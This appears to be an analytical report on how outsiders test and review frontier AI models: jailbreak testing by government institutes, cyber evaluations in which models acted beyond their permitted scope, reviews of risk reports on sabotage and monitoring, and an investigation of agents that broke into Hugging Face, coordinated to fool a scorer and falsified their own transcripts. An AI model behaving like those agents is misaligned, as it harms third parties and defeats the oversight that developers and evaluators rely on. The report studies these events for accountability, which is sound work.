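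The measurement problem is fairly new. In November 2025 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with eight times for Sol under the standard method and almost 900 times if METR discards attempts that involved cheating. A year after the Codex-Max report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

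### Experts who try the model themselves

Fixed tests are also a poor guide to whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test can show that a model answers difficult laboratory questions well. In April 2026 SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could help troubleshoot virology experiments better than experts. But someone planning an attack would need to complete a whole project, including the parts where they don't know what to ask.

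The specialists who tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 worked through whole scenarios of their own. OpenAI wanted them to judge whether the models gave detailed help with particular steps or only summaries that sound informative but wouldn't get anyone further, and a multiple-choice test cannot show that.

The method is limited because experts judged how far the model could take a motivated novice, which was OpenAI's main concern. Experts notice when an answer is wrong and know what to ask next. A novice may do neither, so the experts have to guess how someone much less capable would have fared with the same answers.

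OpenAI says the exercise was part of the overall assessment for both launches and was reported in the system cards, but does not name a safeguard or decision that changed because of the experts.

### What government testers add

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release, and its work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that a government tester can be useful but has little power.

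AISI rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to offer it to the public anyway, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. AISI's experts took six hours to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting past those safeguards that works for dangerous requests in general.

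OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside attackers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI was unable to test that version properly, and OpenAI released the model. The launch version could still have had jailbreaks that nobody had found. AISI had needed only six hours to find the first one, so even a few days of testing the launch version would have been informative.

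Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he says OpenAI's other defences, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts, might have been enough. He objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that they were, and that companies have no obligation to listen to the institutes.

Access is one reason to involve governments even if they can't stop a release. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, AISI was the only non-American organisation included, while central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being left out. A government institute can also warn the people who defend hospitals or power grids before the public learns what a model can do, and it can compare the test results with secret intelligence about real attackers. A non-profit can do little of this. Its findings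 usually go back to the developer and, if the developer agrees, to the public.

But government institutes are exposed to politics. Transformer relays a report that the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then dropped him while he was going through the formalities of joining. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, previously head of science at the Department of Energy.

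The institutes tend to publish only a selection of their findings. For GPT-5.5, the public learned that a jailbreak existed and how long it took to find, but not how to reproduce it, which would have helped attackers. Canada's institute defends this approach in an essay for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the institutes of nine countries and the European Union. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods while withholding jailbreak details and sensitive test questions. Published questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would make them less useful as tests.

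The network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its topics as choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping proper logs. The members had already agreed in February, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, that evaluators should report their uncertainty and check the quality of their results, for instance by analysing transcripts of the model's actions. Even the basic points are worth writing down, because an evaluator who skipped the quality check could have taken Sol's 270 hours at face value.

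The members had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose or how flexible a standard report should be. The guidance is also addressed to evaluators, so it doesn't make developers give them enough time. For evaluators who are short of time, France's institute sensibly recommends establishing beforehand what decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it.

### When a cyber test reaches real systems

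Evaluators test how well a model can hack by putting it in a simulated network and telling it to break in. The two outside tests in which OpenAI's models overstepped their limits were both of this kind and took place in July 2026. Neither was part of the Hugging Face break-in.

| | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test environment | UK AISI | Irregular |
| Internet access | On deliberately, so that models could download tools as a real attacker would | On by mistake |
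| What the models were told | Which networks were in and out of scope, but not how they could use the internet | That they had no internet access |
| What happened | 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol | A model broke into a real website and used credentials it found |
| When OpenAI heard | 3 August | 29 July |

At Irregular, a commercial security firm, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model apparently took the real site for part of the exercise. OpenAI stresses that this was not a sophisticated escape, because the misconfiguration had made the real site reachable and the site had a basic weakness. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular was still investigating but had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

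The events at AISI are harder to explain as a simple mistake. Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside service providers. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, although the set-up failed and there is no evidence that anyone connected to it. Sol was still trying to complete the exercise, but it did not need to do any of this. AISI acknowledged that not giving the models rules for using the internet may have contributed.

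The evaluation started on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute contained the activity within about an hour but did not tell OpenAI for another six days.

The testers were therefore responsible for the set-up in both cases. AISI had chosen to allow internet access without adequate instructions, and Irregular had misconfigured its environment. But OpenAI's models took the actions, and the company had agreed to testing with weaker safeguards. In its account, OpenAI puts much of the emphasis on test configurations, as one would expect from the company that built the models, but it also accepts that the models' growing abilities played a part and that its own approach needed review.

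Anthropic had already halted its own cyber evaluations by the time the AISI run began. OpenAI did not announce a general halt to outside cyber testing on 4 August. Instead it promised to review the conditions for testers within weeks. The review would cover:

- which evaluations count as higher-risk, and what their scope is;
- when testers may have internet access or weaker safeguards;
- how they isolate the test environment, handle passwords and monitor the models;
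- when they must stop a test, and how quickly they must report an incident.

Most of these conditions would make outside tests safer without making them less independent. A deadline for reporting incidents, for example, would have shortened the six-day delay. Developer control over scope and safeguards is harder to judge. A developer that can refuse to lower its safeguards can prevent an evaluator from finding out what the model can do, but it will sometimes have a good security reason to refuse. Cutting off internet access also makes a test less like a real attack, so a model may look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation and would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss shared practices. Irregular began writing a paper on how to contain such tests.

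### Has an outside test ever held up a release?

None of the evaluations above is documented to have delayed a release. OpenAI says more generally that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but the examples it gives are more modest.

The best-documented change is OpenAI's change to its retraining tests for gpt-oss, because METR published its own summary of what it had recommended and how OpenAI responded, in addition to OpenAI's account. But neither OpenAI nor METR has reported that the recommendations changed the release itself.

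AISI found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the weakness before launch, though the evidence for the fix comes from OpenAI itself. If OpenAI did fix it, an outside test changed the product. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding other problems that developers fixed before release, so GPT-5.5 is probably not an isolated case. But it is much easier to ask a company to fix a safeguard than to postpone a launch.

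METR's evaluations of Sol and Opus 5.5 don't show how a developer would respond to a serious objection. METR judged that Sol was below the Critical threshold, and Anthropic described the external results on Opus 5.5 as agreeing with its own, so neither company had to choose between an evaluator's warning and its launch date. The timing would have made that choice difficult. METR tested Sol's final checkpoint, after OpenAI had finished training it, and Anthropic published METR's summary of Opus 5.5 on the day it released the model.

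A staged release gives outsiders somewhat more chance to influence the outcome. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 as a preview before making it generally available, and describes its testing before general availability as its most extensive yet, with human attackers and large-scale automated tests. If an outsider finds a problem during a preview, the company can fix it or keep the model restricted without withdrawing it from everyone.

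Even delaying a release would affect only the model about to go on sale. By the time Opus 5.5 reached customers in September 2026, Anthropic had already finished training at least one of the unreleased models that METR described in November. If Anthropic had held back Opus 5.5, its staff could still have worked with the newer models.

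## What does an outside review of a company's own risk report establish?

Outsiders usually test models shortly before launch, but a risk report can also cover models that a company has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. An outsider who reviews such a report can therefore comment on models that customers may never see. The drawback is that the company wrote the report's argument and gathered most of the evidence for it.

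A reviewer assesses whether a company's existing evidence supports its conclusion, whereas a tester produces new evidence about a model. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first, it broke the report into its main claims and asked of each whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR itself believed the claim. The answers can differ, because a claim can be true even when the reasoning given for it is faulty.

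Reviewers have to take some of the evidence on trust. If a company writes that its monitors caught no sabotage, reviewers can ask how it tested the monitors, but they can rarely run the monitors on the company's records themselves. A review therefore depends heavily on which questions the reviewers think to ask and how carefully the company's staff answer.

### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models at very low but not quite negligible. By sabotage they meant a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Their argument about Claude Opus 4 rested on three general claims:

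- The model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

They also examined nine specific routes to disaster, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of a later model. They argued that the conclusion also held for Opus 4.1.

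METR spent about two months on its review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence for its ruling that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal an ability and had not penalised it for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought.

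Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR had no data of its own on this, but it asked for details. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still follow it. Anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning would then miss the plan.

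METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR was also free to approach other staff. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with the company's. One interview provides very little evidence, though the method would be more informative with a dozen.

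As part of its technical evidence, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR could not directly verify them. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms, so it gives a rough idea of how large a jump in ability to expect.

Based on the report's evidence and reasoning, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about the second claim. Opus 4 might be unable to hide a complex plot, but recognising a test is simple, and a model might do that without writing anything down. Opus 4's good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would then be weaker evidence. METR still thought significant sabotage unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

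An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, after Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. METR calls an issue significant if it adds real uncertainty without changing the main conclusion, and critical if it would make METR disagree with that conclusion.

These revisions improved the report, but the public saw a review of the corrected text, not of Anthropic's original argument. METR's next review covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time, METR (2026) reviewed both the version of 11 February and a revised draft it received on 3 March, then published both reviews with an explanation of how they differed. Anthropic had shared five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to update the public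 report to match the March draft.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR found the argument inadequate. Anthropic started from the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it inferred that the model could not automate dangerous research in those fields either.

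Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to rule anything out. The first step therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

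Someone who put the chance at 1% would have to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, Anthropic would have learned only that none of them thought a replacement more likely than not, but it needed to show that the risk was very low. A larger sample would not have helped, and METR rated the answer options as a more serious problem than the sample size.

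| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | Severity | What METR recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer is "<50%" | It covers everything from no chance to nearly even odds | Significant | Add an answer such as "<1%", or accept any percentage |
| Staff estimate what the model could do | People are poor judges of AI's effect on their work, especially with models they have hardly used | Significant | Say what access people had to the model and for how long; gather other kinds of evidence |
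| 16 respondents | The sample is small | Minor | Ask more people |
| The title names the danger level at stake, and a table asks about abilities "we don't expect to see" | Staff may be nudged towards underrating the model | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Only staff whose answers implied more risk received follow-up messages | They may feel pressure to lower their estimates | Minor | None specific to this point |

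The follow-up messages affected the published result. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

In correspondence, however, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR still considered the published sentence inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one had not answered directly. Readers of the public report could not have found this error, although Opus 4.6's system card disclosed that five people had first answered differently.

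METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Checking only the worrying answers also created a bias, even if nobody felt pressure, because it gave employees who had overestimated the model a chance to reconsider but not those who had underestimated it.

Even a flawless survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR pointed out that AI could make research massively faster without fully automating it. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic's question about replacing a researcher would not necessarily detect this. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It thought this assumption was probably correct but did not investigate it deeply, because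 it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

METR suggested that Anthropic track spending on the inputs to AI research, along with algorithmic efficiency, roughly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Either might change well before a model could replace a researcher. Anthropic could compare fields by measuring models against human experts in each one, or by running randomised trials of how much AI helps people there.

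Anthropic privately shared other evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model, scores on a general index of AI capability and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this evidence pointed towards lower risk but was not enough to establish that the risk was very low.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on months of customer use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. That is a sensible reason to be reassured about Opus 4.6. But a model that is still inside the company has no record of public use, and that is when readers depend most on the company's written argument.

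METR's May review rates no issues as critical, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic's argument was good, because METR had already accepted the conclusion based on evidence from outside the report. Without that evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some issues critical if the answers had been inadequate.

As in March, METR published two reviews, one of the report it had received and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered the question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, since leaving it out slightly overstated what the survey had found. METR dropped those two objections from the updated review and kept the others. Rewording the report could not fix problems with the survey questions, because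 staff had already answered them. METR recommended reading the original review.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, noted that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. METR reviewed the sections on these two risks separately, with very different access for each.

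In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

Reviewers who have only the report can still examine its logic. For example, Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected all their behaviour, but each of its four arguments supported only a weaker claim. Experience with earlier models and alignment tests each suggested that such misalignment was "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how Anthropic had trained these models each suggested that it was only "somewhat unlikely".

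Whether four such arguments justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument alone cuts the odds to a third. Four independent arguments would cut the odds by a factor of 81 (3⁴), leaving odds of 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. If all four rest on the same observation, such as good behaviour in situations the models recognise as tests, they count as only one argument, leaving odds of 1 to 12, or about 8%.

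These figures are invented, but a reviewer can look for this kind of overlap without access to a model. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. To find out whether they do, or whether the company's monitors work as described, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the document.

METR had much more of that evidence for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic had given it a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data for the investigation into how fast the company was developing AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

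Both judgements can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement still matters, because a company that decides too late that it has crossed a threshold will also be late in producing a fuller risk report. Anthropic said in February that it would need to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

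Anthropic's August report lists a threshold for the automation of AI research that had been updated since the February report. By November people were debating whether the company had reached "dramatic acceleration", which is closer than full automation to the danger METR had described in May. It is unclear whether METR's criticism prompted the change in the threshold.

METR's investigation also drew on informal staff polls and interviews, despite its earlier doubts about such evidence. The Indian Express reports that employees using the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The estimated 1.9-fold increase in the company's pace was based on benchmark scores. The two figures measure different things, since faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company equally. But it was useful that METR also had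 the benchmark scores, because anyone with only the staff estimates could easily have overestimated the acceleration.

The November review is better informed than the October one, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can check much of the reasoning about a public survey, but they cannot check inferences from data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

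Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, as ETV Bharat reported. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring that it had crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), argued that the company could not confidently take that position after METR's findings. METR's estimate of the pace covered a newer internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2, which counts in Anthropic's favour. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because METR thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic finished training the model behind Mythos 5.2 after that.

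Anthropic chooses to have these reviews. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company's policy says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, may also request an outside review. It had not requested one of the August report when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

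### Reviewing a method before the results are final

Outside assessors, including METR, commented on OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss early enough for the company to change its procedure. If METR had seen Anthropic's staff survey before anyone filled it in, Anthropic could likewise have easily added a "<1%" option. By the time METR objected, Anthropic could only describe the answers more accurately. A company can still overinterpret the results of a well-designed experiment, so for an important risk report it would make sense to have outsiders comment on the method first and on the finished argument later.

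### When the evaluator writes the assessment

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR chose the question and wrote the assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their internal models and the models' raw chain of thought, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast development was moving. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the results of its staff member's attack on Anthropic's monitoring.

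METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- *Means* covered what harmful actions the agents were able to take.
- *Motive* covered whether they might attempt such actions.
- *Opportunity* covered whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

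METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one robust enough to survive serious efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

A reviewer of a company's report largely follows the company's choice of topics and evidence, but in this exercise METR could set the same question for four companies. It also designed the assessment to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This schedule suits a risk that arises from internal use.

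METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the text of the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

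The companies still had considerable influence. METR depends on good working relationships with them, and it acknowledged that this affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of limited use for finding out which has the weakest safeguards.

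METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any participant could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether any others started and withdrew.

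## What have outsiders established by investigating inside the companies?

In two three-week exercises that METR published in March and October 2026, outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. They found new vulnerabilities both times. Between the two exercises, METR and Redwood Research investigated agents that had already caused serious harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

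*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on the ExploitGym benchmark in July 2026. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. For an estimated 30–40% of the targets, this can't be done through the specified flaw.

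OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders there and used a folder's name to ask for help. Other agents found the folders and answered the same way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They spent days trying to fool this scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

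Some agents sought data held by Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

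OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Six days instead of two

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood work on its premises for two days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Their task was to find out which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, and whether they collaborated or concealed anything. OpenAI added a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

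OpenAI then invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions; the full message-board data had arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | A better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A chronology of the agents' large projects, and the discovery that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

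On their second visit, the investigators found that the 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected left out much of the relevant activity. They drew 100 messages at random and identified 15 that concerned the attack, but could find the agent that had written the message for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It had chosen them by searching for signs of specific steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, it supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board's address.

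This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their set, although a few of the matches were only probable. With one miss in 100, up to about 5% of the messages could have come from agents outside the set. Many transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, so the investigators estimated their overall coverage at a little over 90%.

Without the extra four days, the investigators would have had to publish a report based on two days of work, with no confident conclusions, and they would have missed the falsified transcripts.

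A transcript normally shows each command an agent runs, followed by the computer's output. Some agents interfered with the program that carries out the commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

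### An AI model as the main reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search them and pick out passages for humans to inspect. This work used about $400,000 of free credits, and OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

The Sol agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice errors in it. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The Sol agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When an attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the Sol agent summarising the episode didn't make clear that this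 was deceptive.

Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on Sol, and about 95% ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The investigators did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process its confidential transcripts.

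Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help, and they are clearly right. Because they relied on that help, many of their statements about how often something happened are really about how often Sol reported it.

### Motives and coordination

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

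The investigators had Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it had to choose a primary motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to separate.

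The agents did much more than share tips. One agent that was running low on its computing budget passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent assigned work to others. Some of those agents then recruited more agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. A few recruits hesitated but gave in when pressed. Agents also developed conventions for vetoing an action or claiming responsibility for a task.

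The agents were less orderly than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The leading coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents sometimes conflicted with each other, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

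Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One explained that it was continuing because "task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Such objections rarely had much effect. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

### What the investigators could not do

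- They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either.
- They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask staff for each dataset.
- They could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
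- The agreed scope excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, along with the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies.
- They could not publish freely. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

The conclusion that agents coordinated on a large scale holds despite these limits. It is based on tens of thousands of messages that the agents wrote to each other, and the investigators traced almost all of their sample back to its source. The exact number of attackers is less certain, because it came from Sol's classification of the transcripts. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, which is independent evidence of the attack's scale.

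The conclusion about motive also holds up. The agents could already generate the flags, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little use for stolen answers but could have used information about the scorer. This reasoning supports the conclusion better than Sol's percentages do, because it would still work if Sol had mislabelled many transcripts.

Claims about what the agents did *not* do are much weaker. The investigators found little sign that agents tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks, and no case in which an agent successfully rewrote earlier parts of its transcript. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because Sol's search for falsified commands missed at least one known example and the most successful tampering would leave the least evidence.

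The investigators thought that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, which led the agents to Artifactory and then to one another. This explanation is plausible but untested. With access to the research model, the investigators could have tested it by taking an agent's transcript up to the moment it joined the attack, removing the other agents' messages or telling the agent that the task was impossible, and running it from there many times to see how often it still joined. OpenAI encrypted the model and has not said that it deleted the model, so someone may still be able to run that experiment.

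Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. This may be a reasonable view of where AI is heading, but the investigation could not test it because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the question of whether these agents would go further.

### OpenAI's own report

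OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, the same day as the outside report. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew on the outside investigation and had other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

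The two reports agree that the unreleased research model was the main driver of the attack. OpenAI covers much that the outsiders could not, including the failure of its safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. It adds that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed to the behaviour. If training did contribute, that is probably the most useful finding for preventing another incident, and it comes only from OpenAI.

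The outsiders' report is better evidence than OpenAI's of how the agents reasoned, because it includes excerpts of their reasoning. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for including essentially none of the models' reasoning verbatim. Readers of the outsiders' report can at least judge for themselves whether "task impossible, peers doing it" sounds like confusion about the rules.

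The outside report also shows that OpenAI's response to an outage didn't stop agents from exchanging messages. On 26 June, agents that were already exchanging messages through Artifactory found a way to get administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability behind the administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. They didn't need administrator access for this, because any agent allowed to install packages could also create folders.

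Anyone trying to hold OpenAI accountable would want an independent assessment of whether it knew enough by 7 July to keep the evaluations paused. The investigators could describe the restart, but judging the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident was outside their scope.

### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's description of the proposal, a thorough investigation would first establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work.

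| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
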